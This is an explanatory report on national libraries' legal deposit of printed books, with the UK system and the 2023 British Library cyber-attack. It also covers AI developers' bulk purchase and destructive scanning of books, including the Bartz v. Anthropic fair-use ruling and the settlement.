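# Legal deposit of printed books and whether national libraries could supply AI training data

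## What legal deposit is and why AI developers want printed books

Legal deposit requires publishers to give copies of what they publish to designated libraries, which keep them permanently. The deposit library is usually the country's national library. The requirement applies regardless of quality, so these libraries collect parish histories, cookery books and forgotten thrillers as well as classics. A library that has received books this way for a century or more owns a large part of what its country has printed.

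Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text. Since at least 2024, some of the companies that build them have bought printed books in bulk, cut off the spines and scanned the pages. States already require publishers to hand over copies of every book. Copyright law mostly determines whether those copies could be used to train AI, while whether they should be depends largely on why publishers had to hand them over.

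### What the duty covers

UNESCO's *Guidelines for Legal Deposit Legislation* (Larivière, 2000) defines legal deposit as a statutory requirement that any company, public body or private person producing documents in multiple copies give one or more of those copies to a recognised national institution. The guidelines set out minimum standards for governments drafting deposit laws, though Larivière stresses that there is no one model law.

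National libraries collect material published in multiple copies, such as books and newspapers, while national archives mainly keep government records, such as ministers' letters and department files, which usually exist in one copy and have no public audience. In the Netherlands, according to the Compendium of Cultural Policies & Trends, the National Archive in The Hague is the archive of central government, and the national library collects the books. The Bahamas and Senegal sent their deposit copies to the national archives when Larivière wrote, but the books that interest AI developers are nearly always in libraries.

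By 1990, about 139 countries had some form of official deposit scheme. France puts the duty to deposit in its heritage code, the United States puts it in its copyright statute, and the United Kingdom's current Act dates from 2003. The Netherlands has no such law. Its national library, KB, relies on voluntary deposit under an agreement with the publishers' association that either side can end with six months' notice. A Dutch publisher that disliked what the library did with its books could stop sending them.

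Many countries have also added electronic deposit, which covers e-books, online journals and websites. Finnish figures in *Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025), a volume from the Conference of European National Librarians (CENL), show printed output starting to decline while digital output rises, so the libraries now have to look after both printed and digital works.

### Where it came from

France was the first country to require legal deposit. Under the Ordinance of Montpellier, which Francis I issued on 28 December 1537, nobody could sell a book until a copy had gone to the library in the king's castle. The stated aim was to have the books at hand if they were ever forgotten. Saby (2013), in *Approche historique du dépôt légal en France*, sees surveillance of the book trade at a time of religious conflict as a secondary aim. The ordinance worked badly, and later kings had to confirm it many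 times. An edict of 1617 tied deposit to the royal privilege, an exclusive right to sell a book and the closest thing France then had to copyright.

Legal deposit in England began as a private agreement. On 12 December 1610 Thomas Man, Master of the Stationers' Company, the London guild of the book trade, agreed to supply Sir Thomas Bodley's new library at Oxford with a free copy of every book registered at the Company's hall. The Stationers' Company's *Keeping Everything Forever* (2024) describes the agreement as the founding document of legal deposit. It also records that a decree of Star Chamber, a royal court, strengthened the agreement in 1637. Parliament then made deposit a general duty. The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* required every printer to reserve three copies "of the best and largest Paper" and deliver them before putting the book on sale, one to the King's Library and one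 each to the universities of Oxford and Cambridge.

For a while, copyright depended on deposit. Britain's first copyright statute, of 1709, made nine deposit copies a condition of protection, and the United States and France adopted similar rules in the 1790s. The Berne Convention of 1886, the main international copyright treaty, ended this in most countries, because its members may not make copyright depend on any formality. Belgium concluded that it had to abolish deposit itself, and did not bring it back until 1966. Most other countries kept deposit as a duty but stopped making copyright depend on it, Larivière explains. A publisher in a Berne country therefore now has copyright whether or not it deposits its books, and gets no legal right in exchange for them.

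States have also changed the purpose of deposited copies. A Swedish edict of 1661 justified deposit by the king's need to know what his subjects were printing, and in 1810 Napoleon had the French copies sent to the Ministry of Police. A proposal to put deposited books to a new use therefore has precedents, though unflattering ones.

### What the copies are for now

According to Larivière, the modern purposes of legal deposit are to preserve the nation's published output, compile a national bibliography from it and give researchers access to it. He notes that some people regard deposit without payment as a discriminatory tax or as confiscation of private property. He replies that a national collection should not depend on whether a government votes the money to buy books each year, and that publishers also benefit from free cataloguing and from a guaranteed surviving copy if their own is lost.

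The *Statement on Legal Deposit* (2011) from IFLA, the international federation of library associations, sets two limits. Governments should not use deposit to get free publications for their libraries, and libraries should not let the use of deposited works "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". Neither limit is legally binding, but an argument about AI would start from them. A librarian could say that training a model is a form of research, which is one of the purposes of the collection. A publisher could answer that it can now sell permission to train on its books, and that a state undercuts those sales if it takes the books for free and passes them to developers.

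The publisher's answer also has some practical weight. According to IFLA's *Statutory legal deposit*, many countries report that they have no provisions for enforcing their deposit laws, and some publishers would rather avoid the expense of depositing books. A library in such a country depends on publishers' goodwill, and could receive fewer new books if it used its collection in ways they opposed.

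### The paper and the copyright

A deposit library owns the paper copy of a book, but the author, publisher or other rights holder keeps the copyright. Almost every dispute over training AI on deposited books stems from this split.

Owning a book does not ordinarily mean owning its copyright. In the United States, section 202 of the copyright statute, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Ownership of copyright as distinct from ownership of material object*, provides that transferring the object "does not of itself convey any rights in the copyrighted work". Someone who buys a novel may read, lend, resell or destroy it, but may not make copies. Larivière applies the same rule to deposit and urges governments to explain it clearly to libraries and publishers. IASA's *Policy Guidelines for the Legal Deposit of Sound and Audiovisual Recordings* contain the same rule for records and films.

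Copyright restricted even copying for preservation. In 2000, Larivière found that Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States let libraries copy protected works that were lost or damaged and no longer for sale. No country let its libraries make backup copies of everything in advance. A national library that needed special permission to preserve its own holdings could not assume that owning them allowed it to train AI on them.

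Once a book's copyright expires, it enters the public domain, and anyone who can get hold of it may copy it. In 2024, this applied to books published in the United States before 1929, and the cut-off advances by a year each January.

### From the shelf to the training corpus

Copyright includes the exclusive right to reproduce a work, and saving a text on a computer counts as reproducing it. Adding an in-copyright book from a library's stacks to a training corpus, the text a language model learns from, therefore involves reproducing the book.

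Staff first fetch the volume and check that it can stand handling, which is slow and costs money but copies nothing. An operator then images the book by photographing every page or feeding loose pages through a scanner. The images reproduce the whole book, so they are the first copy in law. Optical character recognition (OCR) software then turns the images into machine-readable text, which is a second copy. Imaging and OCR together make up digitisation.

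OCR output needs cleaning. Page numbers and running heads interrupt sentences, words stay split at the ends of lines, and old typefaces cause misreadings. Engineers clean this up with software, and each version they save is another copy. Books that are already digital need work too. The researchers who built The Pile, a large public dataset, had to rewrite an e-book converter so that tables and numbered lists came out properly (Tarkowski, Keller and colleagues, 2024, *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training*).

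After cleaning the text, engineers remove duplicates. A deposit library may hold a dozen editions of the same novel, and a model is more likely to memorise a passage word for word if it appears many times in the training data. Engineers usually compute a short numerical fingerprint for each passage and compare the fingerprints. A fingerprint is too short to contain the text, but the software has to load the text to compute it.

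Next, a program splits the text into tokens, the units that a language model processes. A token is often part of a word, so "incompetence" might become three. In an example from Tarkowski and colleagues, 252 characters make 57 tokens. The program then replaces each token with a number. Tarkowski and colleagues are right that the result is not a copy of the original in its original form, but the numbers convert straight back into sentences, and it is hard to see why a court would treat the file as anything but another copy.

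Training is the last step. Tarkowski and colleagues imagine a 900-page book of 400,000 words, which engineers would cut into around 50 pieces and shuffle, so the model might process part of chapter 9 long before chapter 1. The model predicts each next token in a piece, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The computers hold temporary copies of the pieces during training. Lawyers disagree about whether the finished weights are also a copy. In November 2025 the High Court in London held, in Getty Images v Stability AI, that an image generator's weights did not store the pictures it was trained on. A week later a Munich court held, in GEMA v OpenAI, that a language model which could reproduce song lyrics did contain them.

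A library needs permission to scan a book, even before any AI company is involved. It needs permission again to send the scans to someone else, because a right to scan for preservation does not normally include a right to share them.

A text and data mining (TDM) exception in copyright law lets people copy protected works for computer analysis without asking the owner, under conditions that vary widely. Some exceptions cover only research bodies or non-commercial work. Many require lawful access, meaning the user must already have a legal right to read the work, and some let rights holders opt out. In the United States, the equivalent argument is fair use, which judges decide case by case by weighing several factors.

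The alternative is a licence, a contract in which the rights holder allows named uses, usually for a fee and a fixed period. Licences suit current books from large publishers but not most of the rest of a national library's collection. Tarkowski and colleagues point out that most books in copyright are out of print, that no official registry lists their owners, and that even a well-funded developer might be unable to find anyone to pay. Some countries address this with an extended collective licence, which a representative body grants and which by law also covers rights holders who are not its members.

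### Why developers want books

AI developers want books partly for their length. Few web pages run to more than a few thousand words, while a book develops an argument or a plot over hundreds of pages. Tarkowski and colleagues argue that a model trained on such text gets better at connecting ideas over long stretches. They also cite editing, which filters out a good deal of bad prose, and the fact that books cover centuries and languages that the web covers thinly. Cutting books into pieces reduces the advantage of length but does not remove it, since each piece is still longer than the average web page. These arguments are plausible but rest more on reasoning than on measurement, and Tarkowski and colleagues concede that the benefits depend on which books are used. Researchers in Norway have since tried to measure the effect.

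Much of this text is also missing from the web. Most books have never been digitised, and a developer who has already used the public web has to look elsewhere for more human writing. Some turned to Books3, a dataset of more than 170,000 books that apparently came from a site with no right to distribute all of them. It now features in lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Bloomberg. A company that buys a printed book at least owns its copy lawfully, though its right to scan the book and train on it remains open to argument.

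Google scanned books much earlier, largely by borrowing them from libraries. Tarkowski and colleagues put its total at 40 million books and quote an estimate of $400 million for the first 25 million or so, about $16 each. The biggest AI companies can afford that but universities and small firms cannot, which is the best argument for letting a public collection scan the books once for everybody.

The last reason is that older books contain no AI-written text. Such text has spread across the web since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and developers worry that models trained on it will pick up other models' errors and lose some of the variety of human writing. Old snapshots of the web are just as free of chatbot prose, and developers already have those, so this argument for books is weaker than it sounds. It also doesn't apply to new books. A deposit library must take whatever publishers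 print, so its newest shelves already include books written partly or wholly by AI. A developer who wanted only human writing would have to stop at about 2022 or trust publishers to say which later books were written by people.

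## The United Kingdom: how printed books are deposited and kept

Publishers in the United Kingdom must deposit copies of their printed books under the *Legal Deposit Libraries Act 2003*, which took effect in February 2004 and replaced a section of the Copyright Act 1911. The Act changed little for printed books. The UK government (2013) described it as reaffirming existing duties in guidance on the later rules for electronic works. Six libraries receive books under the Act: the British Library, the national libraries of Scotland and Wales, the university libraries of Cambridge and Oxford (Oxford's is called the Bodleian), and the library of Trinity College Dublin.

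### What the Act requires

Anyone who publishes a printed work in the UK must deposit a copy and pay for both the copy and its delivery. Printed works include books, pamphlets, magazines, newspapers, sheet music and maps. Publishing means issuing copies to the public, whether or not anyone pays for them. According to the Agency for the Legal Deposit Libraries' *FAQs*, works without an ISBN, the book trade's identifying number, also count. A walking club that prints a guide to local footpaths and gives it away therefore has the same duty as a commercial publisher.

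Publishers must deliver a copy of every printed work to the British Library within one month of publication, whether or not the library asks for it. The copy must match the best copies produced for publication in the UK, and the library must give a written receipt.

The other five libraries are entitled to a printed work only if they request it in writing, no later than 12 months after publication. They can make the request before publication, and one request can cover all future issues of a magazine. The publisher must deliver within a month of publication or of the request, whichever is later. These copies need only match the quality of the version produced in the largest number. If a press issues 300 clothbound copies and 3,000 paperbacks of the same book on the same day, the British Library should get a clothbound copy, and any of the other five that ask should get paperbacks.

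The Act does not apply to a work that is "substantially the same" as one already published in the same medium in the UK, so a publisher has to deposit a revised edition but not a straight reprint. A paperback published a year after the hardback with the same text seems to be exempt too, though the Act leaves ministers to settle doubtful cases by regulation. When the same work comes out both on paper and electronically, the publisher has to deposit only one of the two. For a large share of new books, this rule now determines whether the libraries receive a paper copy.

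If a publisher fails to deliver a book, the library can ask the county court, or the sheriff in Scotland, to order it to comply. Where the publisher cannot comply, or an order would be inappropriate, the court may instead make it pay the library up to the cost of making good the failure, which for most books is about the price of a copy. The Act sets no fine. Legal costs aside, a publisher that loses in court is little worse off than one that deposited on time, so a library seems unlikely to sue over one £12 paperback. Suing makes more sense when a large publisher stops depositing altogether.

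### From the publisher to the shelf

A small press in Leeds that prints 300 copies of a local canal history, for example, must send one copy to the British Library's Legal Deposit Office at Boston Spa, West Yorkshire, within a month of publication. The other five legal deposit libraries jointly maintain the Agency for the Legal Deposit Libraries in Edinburgh, which requests and receives printed books for them. The press sends the Agency five copies in one parcel, and the Agency distributes them. Many publishers send their five copies before the Agency requests them, and some still post single copies to each library. In total, the press gives away six copies, or 2% of its print run, and pays the postage.

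Trinity College Dublin, now outside the UK, gained its deposit right in 1801, when Ireland joined the United Kingdom, and kept it after Irish independence. Apart from one delivery rule, the 2003 Act gives Trinity the same claim to British printed books as the other four. If any other library names no delivery address, the publisher must deliver to the library itself, but this default does not apply to Trinity. Any address a library names must be in the UK or electronic, so a British publisher never has to post a printed book to Dublin. The Agency's Edinburgh address serves Trinity too. Irish publishers send four copies to an office at Trinity, for Oxford, Cambridge and the national libraries of Scotland and Wales.

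Staff at Boston Spa stamp the book as legal deposit, record its arrival and catalogue it. Readers can only request books that are in the catalogue. Most deposited books also get an entry in the British National Bibliography, which librarians and booksellers use to choose stock.

The other libraries process their copies separately, and some copies end up in a different library from the one that claimed them. In Scotland, law books go to the Faculty of Advocates, the body of independent lawyers whose library held the deposit right from 1710. Cunnea, Hamilton and colleagues recount in *The Influence of Legal Deposit Legislation on the Digital Collections* that the Faculty gave 750,000 non-legal items to found the National Library of Scotland in 1925 but kept its claim to legal works. A reader in Edinburgh can consult the canal history in the reading room but cannot borrow it.

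### How much arrives

The British Library received over 195,000 physical items under legal deposit in the year to March 2025 (British Library, *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25*, 2025), about a third fewer than the 290,000 it received in 2018/19 (British Library, *Annual Report and Accounts 2018/19*). Both totals include newspapers, magazines and maps, so the number of books is smaller. Large publishers' move to electronic deposit probably explains much of the fall, though disruption after the 2023 cyber-attack may explain some of it.

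The decline in paper is still slower than the growth in files. In the last full year before the attack, the libraries' shared electronic deposit collection grew by 2.34 million items, and the archive of UK websites by 216 terabytes. The British Library's *Annual Report and Accounts 2022/23* records no equivalent decline on the physical side after ten years of rapid digital growth. In October 2026 the whole collection held over 170 million items and was growing by more than eight kilometres of shelving and nearly a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data a year, according to the British Library's *Growing Knowledge* (2026). Those totals include purchases, gifts and manuscripts as well as legal deposits.

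The National Library of Scotland holds over 26 million physical and over 24 million digital items, according to its *Annual Accounts 2024/25*. Some five years earlier, Cunnea and colleagues estimated that about 13 million of the printed items had come through legal deposit since 1710. A developer who wanted British books would find one very large collection in England and several others that largely overlap with it.

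### How the libraries keep the paper

The main protection for a printed book is that several institutions hold it. According to Cunnea and colleagues, each library receives its own copy and stores it in a secure, temperature-controlled building. If a fire or flood destroyed the canal history at Boston Spa, there would be other copies in Aberystwyth, Oxford, Cambridge, Edinburgh and Dublin. In *About Legal Deposit*, the Agency gives this as a reason for having six libraries. However, a book may be in fewer than six, because five of the libraries hold only what they asked for and the publisher then sent. A popular novel from a big publisher may well be in all six, while a pamphlet from a village history society may be in only one.

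Conservators treat very few books individually. In 2024/25 the British Library repaired over 2,500 items and gave 7,500 new boxes or better storage, out of a collection of more than 170 million. It preserves nearly everything else by keeping the building at the right temperature and leaving the books undisturbed. The number of physical items that readers use has also fallen, by 81% in ten years according to the British Library's *Our new strategy and future services* (2026), and reader visits have fallen from almost 400,000 a year to around 162,000.

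Space is the larger problem. In 2025 the library was close to finishing an automated store at Boston Spa with about 225 kilometres of shelving, which it expects to give it enough room for print into the middle of the century. That estimate looks sound, since the store would take about 28 years to fill if the collection keeps growing by eight kilometres a year. After that the library will need money for another building, and its budget is already tight. Its government funding has fallen by about a third in real terms since 2010, and it expects to spend around £7 million more than its income this year.

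### Could a scan replace the book?

The 2003 Act does not require libraries to keep printed books. It restricts what they may do with electronic deposit copies, including disposing of them unless regulations permit it, but these restrictions do not apply to paper. The promise to keep deposited printed books permanently comes from the libraries' own policy, currently a joint collecting framework for 2023 to 2030 published by the National Library of Wales. In it, the six libraries state that they do not dispose of legal deposit material and retain it in perpetuity, "though this might be achieved by change of format".

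Read literally, the proviso would let a library scan the canal history, keep the file and throw away the paper, because it would still be retaining the work in another format. The proviso does not limit format changes to damaged books or obsolete computer files, and it does not require another library to keep a paper copy. It is only policy, and the libraries could tighten or loosen it when they replace the framework.

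The rest of the document supports a narrower reading. In the same passage, the libraries promise long-term preservation of print and of changing digital formats. For digital works, a change of format is routine maintenance, in which staff convert old file types before the software that reads them disappears. Elsewhere the libraries write that formats are not "neutral" for readers and that print sometimes has advantages over a digital alternative. They name illustrated art books, children's picture books and sheet music as works that publishers may continue to deposit on paper. They also describe print preservation as a matter of holding several copies across the six libraries, so a library that discarded its paper copies would weaken an arrangement the others rely on.

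So the policy probably permits a digital copy to replace the paper one, and it does not guarantee that the paper will survive. But the framework sets out no programme for replacing paper copies, and a library would also need a right under copyright law to make the scan. The loss would depend on how many libraries did this. If one of the six replaced its canal history with a good scan, researchers could still check the scan against five originals. If all six did, each assuming that another had kept the paper, every scanning error would become permanent and nobody could scan the book again with better equipment. AI companies that pulp the books they have bought also rely on other copies surviving somewhere, most likely in a deposit library.

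The libraries could also receive digital copies instead of paper ones. The framework raises the possibility of changing the law to let publishers deposit digital facsimiles of newspapers and magazines that now arrive in print. For many books, digital deposit required no change in the law.

### What the system misses

The joint framework describes legal deposit as largely successful at collecting everything published in the UK and Ireland. Most of the gaps are in small-scale publishing. Self-published authors, charities and campaign groups often do not think of themselves as publishers, and the libraries struggle to find out about books that never pass through the commercial trade. The framework calls for better data on such publications and more research into self-publishing, which suggests that the libraries do not know how much they are missing.

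The 12-month limit makes some omissions hard to repair. If the Agency hears of the canal history 18 months after publication, the five libraries can no longer demand it and must buy a copy or ask for one as a favour. The British Library's entitlement has no such limit, but a small press may have sold out or closed by then. Other books are missing because the libraries never requested them. A library may also decline items that others take, and in exceptional cases all of them exclude a whole type of publication, such as stationery with no editorial content.

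Most foreign books are missing because the duty applies only to publication in the UK, with Irish books covered by Ireland's own law. A novel published in New York without a British or Irish publisher is therefore not covered. The British Library has to buy the foreign books it wants, and it buys only some. Films and sound recordings are also excluded. For an AI developer, the gap among small publishers is more serious than the foreign gap. A French or American book is usually in another country's deposit library, but a pamphlet that none of the six libraries collected may not survive anywhere.

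Since the 2023 cyberattack, the British Library has stamped new printed deposits and stored them securely. As of its 2024/25 report, it still could not fully record or catalogue them, so readers may not find them in the catalogue. The library expects the backlog to take years to clear. There were delays before the attack too, mostly with digital deposits. According to the framework, there were long waits to process new files and set up new publishers.

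### Electronic deposit since 2013

In 2003 Parliament gave ministers the power to extend deposit to electronic works, but the regulations that did so did not take effect until April 2013. In the meantime the libraries relied on a voluntary code and agreements with individual publishers. The regulations cover e-books, online journals, digital maps and websites, but not private social media messages or works that consist only of sound or film.

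The Agency requires publishers to deposit printed works in print unless they have a confirmed agreement to deposit electronically. Each agreement covers all of a publisher's relevant books or journal articles, because the libraries could not decide title by title. About half of the books and half of the journal titles that the libraries receive now come as digital files, and the publishers depositing this way include some of the biggest literary and academic houses. By March 2022 the libraries had received more than 700,000 books and 8 million journal articles in digital form under these agreements.

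For these titles, one file replaces six paper copies. Cunnea and colleagues explain that most files go first to the British Library, whose system sends copies to four storage nodes: the library's buildings at St Pancras in London and at Boston Spa, and the national libraries of Scotland and Wales. If a file becomes corrupt or a disk fails, the node tries to repair the file from its own disks and, if that fails, fetches a fresh copy from another node. If the Scottish node goes down, readers in Edinburgh automatically get the files from another one, usually London. Such switches happened three or four times a year, mostly during maintenance. The publisher saves the cost of printing and posting six books, and all six libraries get the same collection, which paper deposit never guaranteed.

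Deposited e-books need no scanning, but deposit law restricts them more than printed books. Readers can open them only on a library computer inside one of the six libraries, and the National Library of Scotland's *Legal deposit explained* adds that only one person at a time can view an item. Readers cannot download an e-book, email it or photograph the screen. According to Cambridge University Libraries' *Electronic Legal Deposit*, they can get a printout of one chapter or 5% of a book, whichever is greater, for £2 a request, because the law requires a charge. The 2003 Act also bars libraries from copying these files or passing them to anyone else unless regulations allow it.

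### The 2023 cyber-attack

On a Saturday in late October 2023, staff at the British Library's St Pancras reading rooms found that none of their computers worked because of a ransomware attack, in which criminals disable an organisation's systems and demand payment to restore them. *Inside the British Library’s three years of chaos* (Kersley, 2026) reports that researchers' requests piled up while a small weekend crew had no senior colleague to ask, and that staff then improvised paper request slips. "It put the library back into the Stone Age," one of them recalled.

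Access returned in stages over years. Full access to the physical collection and remote ordering to the reading rooms returned during 2024/25. Access to electronic deposits took longer. On 4 March 2025, more than 16 months after the attack, readers at the partner libraries could again open e-books and journal articles through an interim system. The British Library's own readers regained access in April 2026, when the library announced the return in *Electronic legal deposit material available* (2026). Until then, anyone who needed a deposited e-book had to go to a partner library, and Cambridge offered British Library members free membership.

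In April 2026 the restored service still covered only material from before October 2023. Silver (2026), then the library's interim chief executive, promised in *Transforming the British Library* that up-to-date e-books and journals would follow "early in the new year", more than three years after the attack. The archive of UK websites returned to the reading rooms only in autumn 2026, as Silver's successor, Bate (2026), noted that November in *The changes we must make*.

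The older files survived, but staff had to check a huge quantity of data for security and build new systems to open it. Cambridge described the web archive as safe while it was still inaccessible. Any loss would be in material the library should have collected afterwards. The British Library has reported gaps in its digital collecting that it still has to identify and fill. It may still be possible to find a printed book in a shop if the publisher failed to send it in 2024, but a web page that nobody captured that year may no longer exist.

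The four nodes had protected the collection against failing disks and local breakdowns, but they did not keep it readable, because readers in all six libraries depended on a service that the British Library ran. The digital maps were on a different system, so Cambridge readers could use them throughout. Readers could also still use some Scottish e-books from government bodies and charities, which the National Library of Scotland continued to collect and made openly available online.

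Printed books fared better because the copies in Oxford, Cambridge, Aberystwyth, Edinburgh and Dublin belong to separate institutions with their own buildings, catalogues and staff, so an attack on computers in London did not affect them. The books at St Pancras were also intact, but readers could not get most of them because the library's catalogue and ordering system were digital. A collection of 170 million items is close to unusable without a working catalogue.

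The attack did not remove the advantages of digital files, which take up no shelving, can be searched and enlarged, and cost far less to deliver to six places. But they need constant attention from skilled people. The framework had warned in 2023 that parts of the digital work depended on so few specialists that they were possible "single points of failure". A book can sit untouched in a cool store for decades, but a file kept that long has to be checked and eventually converted to stay safe.

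The safest system would keep paper copies in several libraries and digital copies on systems that do not all fail together. The UK had something like this for titles that arrived in print and that a library later scanned. For the half of new books that now arrive only as files, it has only digital copies, and their security remains in doubt. In June 2026 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned that national museums and galleries had not learned from high-profile attacks and were still highly vulnerable, as Scroxton (2026) reported in *UK’s cultural institutions failing on cyber security, warns PAC*.

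## Commercial book buying and destructive scanning, 2024 to 2026

AI companies that wanted printed books have mostly bought them second-hand. The best-documented buyer is Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude chatbot, because three authors sued it and the court released many of its internal documents. Other buyers have disclosed very little, and rumours about them spread in the summer of 2026.

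### Project Panama

Anthropic first got its books from pirate sites, downloading more than seven million copies in 2021 and 2022, according to Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. At least five million came from Library Genesis and two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. The company could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic later became less keen on training on pirated copies "for legal reasons", though it kept them.

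In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and asked him to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little legal and business difficulty as possible. That spring Turvey sent an email or two to large publishers about licences, then let the conversations lapse. Judge William Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had persisted, since another big technology company soon signed one with a major publisher. Instead, Turvey's team wrote to distributors and retailers about buying printed books in bulk.

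Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, many of them used. Its contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed the pages to size, scanned them and threw away the paper. Each book became a PDF with page images and searchable text. Anthropic planned to keep the files forever, whether or not it trained on them. Alsup described two models, each trained on only a fraction of the scanned books.

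Brown, a rare book dealer in Portland, Oregon, draws on the court papers in *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI*. Brown writes that Anthropic chose used books because they were cheaper and bought most of them from very large dealers such as Better World Books, Thrift Books and, in Britain, World of Books. An internal document gives cost as the reason for cutting them. Anthropic's lawyers insisted that "book" meant a work with an ISBN, which publishers began using around 1970. If the buyers followed this definition, the project left out almost everything printed before then. But lawyers may define a word narrowly to limit a lawsuit, so the definition is weak evidence of what the company bought.

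The name Project Panama reached the public slowly. Both sides had asked the court to seal so many documents that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) refers to an "epidemic of oversealing". The Washington Post reported on the newly released documents in January 2026. Literary Hub's *Anthropic didn't want us to know* quotes the Post's report on one planning document, which described an effort to "destructively scan all the books in the world" and said that Anthropic did not want the work to be known. Landymore, in Futurism, takes this as a sign that the company knew how bad the destruction would look. That is probably right, since the Post also found that some employees had misgivings, but a company competing for training data would also have had commercial reasons for secrecy.

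### What the judge decided

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup ruled on fair use in June 2025, before any trial, and treated training, downloading and scanning as separate uses.

Alsup held that training Claude on the books was fair use and "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it used the works for a very different purpose from the original one. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users copies of their books. Alsup accepted for the sake of argument that the models had memorised works almost word for word, but noted that other software filtered what reached the public. His ruling therefore offers little protection to a company whose chatbot reproduces long passages.

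Alsup held that it was not fair use for Anthropic to build a permanent library from pirated copies and keep books it had decided never to train on. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) quotes him as calling such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if a company used the copies for training at once and then deleted them. He said he did not need to decide the case on that rule.

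Scanning the purchased books was fair use for a separate reason, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Anthropic had bought the books "fair and square" and could dispose of them as it liked, and converting them to digital files to save space and allow searching was a "mere format change".

Destroying the paper copies helped Anthropic here. "One replaced the other," Alsup wrote, in a passage that Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* quotes. He contrasted this with earlier cases, including those on Google's book scanning and home video recording, in which copying added at least one copy. He also relied on the lack of evidence that Anthropic had shown, shared or sold the files outside the company. Destroying the original makes the defence easier but can't be necessary, since Google and the makers of video recorders won their cases even though the number of copies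 rose.

If a company scans a book without harming it, keeps the file and sells the book or gives it to a library, there are two copies where there had been one, and Alsup's reasoning about replacement no longer applies. Cutting books apart to scan them is therefore both the cheapest method and the one with the clearest legal support. Anthropic chose cutting in 2024, before the ruling, to save money. Companies that started later may have weighed both cost and legal risk, and the Law Society of Ireland's *Destructive scanning and the ‘fair use’ doctrine* suggests that the judgment may be the real cause of the second-hand boom.

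A deposit library that supplied scans to an AI company would be in a weaker legal position than Anthropic was, because it would keep the printed books and send the scans to another party. Alsup's holding on training might still help the company, but his holding on scanning would do little for the library.

The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, argues in *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* that the scanning part of the ruling is wrong because courts had already held that a change of format is not transformative. It cites Capitol Records v. ReDigi, about a marketplace for second-hand music files, and Hachette v. Internet Archive, about a website that lent out scans of printed books. Those are serious precedents, but in both cases the copies reached other people, while Anthropic's scans stayed inside the company. Both decisions also came from a federal appeals court in New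 York, whose rulings do not bind a judge in California. The Guild's complaint that Alsup ruled before the parties had gathered full evidence of harm to the authors' sales seems harder to answer.

### The settlement

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated books, and the parties filed their *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) on 5 September 2025. Brown puts the number of books at 500,000, which works out at $3,000 each. A used paperback could cost Anthropic a few dollars, and copyright owners get nothing for the books it bought and scanned, because Alsup had already ruled that scanning them was lawful.

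A class-action settlement needs a judge's approval. The authors' lawyers requested final approval on 19 March in a *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), with a hearing set for 23 April. On 8 April Martínez-Olguín (2026), the judge who had taken over the case, told the lawyers to publish further objections and to submit a revised draft order by the end of the month. The settlement was still awaiting final approval that spring, seven months after the parties signed it.

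The settlement also ended the fair use dispute before an appeals court could hear it. Alsup is a trial judge, so other judges may follow or reject his ruling. Brown counts more than a hundred lawsuits against AI companies and expects that resolving the copyright questions will take years and probably require the Supreme Court.

### The orders of 2026: evidence and rumour

In the second half of 2025, smaller booksellers began receiving unusual bulk orders. The buyers had names such as Red Sparrow Project and Green Parrot Project, ordered dozens or hundreds of unrelated titles at a time and did not haggle, according to *AI's Need for Content Has Put Rare-Book Dealers in a Bind* (Wall Street Journal, August 2026). A Brooklyn dealer roughly doubled his revenue by selling books like *Marriage Litigation in Medieval England*. Jessica DuPont, who sells online from New York's Hudson Valley, went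 from about three orders a day to dozens, according to Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026), which summarises a December New York Times article.

Many sellers in many places describe the same pattern, so the orders clearly took place. The buyers are much harder to identify, because online marketplaces conceal who they are and route the books through the marketplaces' own warehouses.

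The best evidence concerns Amazon. For *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, an investigation published by the technology news site 404 Media, Maiberg (2026) persuaded a bookseller to hide a tracking device in an order of around 1,000 books. The order travelled from California to a warehouse in Kenosha, Wisconsin, stayed there for about two weeks, and ended up at an Amazon building in Las Vegas. Amazon employees had already written online that their unit there, VGT3, only cut and scanned books.

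The Wall Street Journal independently found a seller who had hidden trackers in two books. One book also passed through Kenosha and northern Las Vegas, near Amazon buildings, then crossed the border to Mexicali, to a spot where a map shows a large recycled-paper plant. The other stopped in Addison, Illinois, at an address matching that of a company with a big book-scanning business. Amazon told both publications that it buys books through commercial channels to improve its products and services, and it did not dispute the scanning. Together, the trackers, the employees and the shared route are very strong evidence of Amazon's role, though the company has not admitted it.

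Evidence about companies other than Anthropic and Amazon is limited. Elon Musk wrote on X that he had asked SpaceX's AI team to put rare books in a library and scan them "the hard way", which suggests that the team was cutting up other books, but SpaceX gave the Journal no details. The Atlantic investigated the bulk orders but could not determine who was behind them, according to The Collectors Companion, a British trade publication.

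Two of the most widely repeated stories describe offers and enquiries but no proven purchase. In July 2026 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported that ISBNdb, which runs a large database of book details, was advertising a service to find printed books for AI developers and telling clients that "the optics problem is real". Nine days later the company took the pages down. It said it had never bought, scanned or sold a book and had only been testing the market, 404 Media reported. The advertisement is good evidence that somebody thought AI companies would pay for such a service, but not that ISBNdb supplied one.

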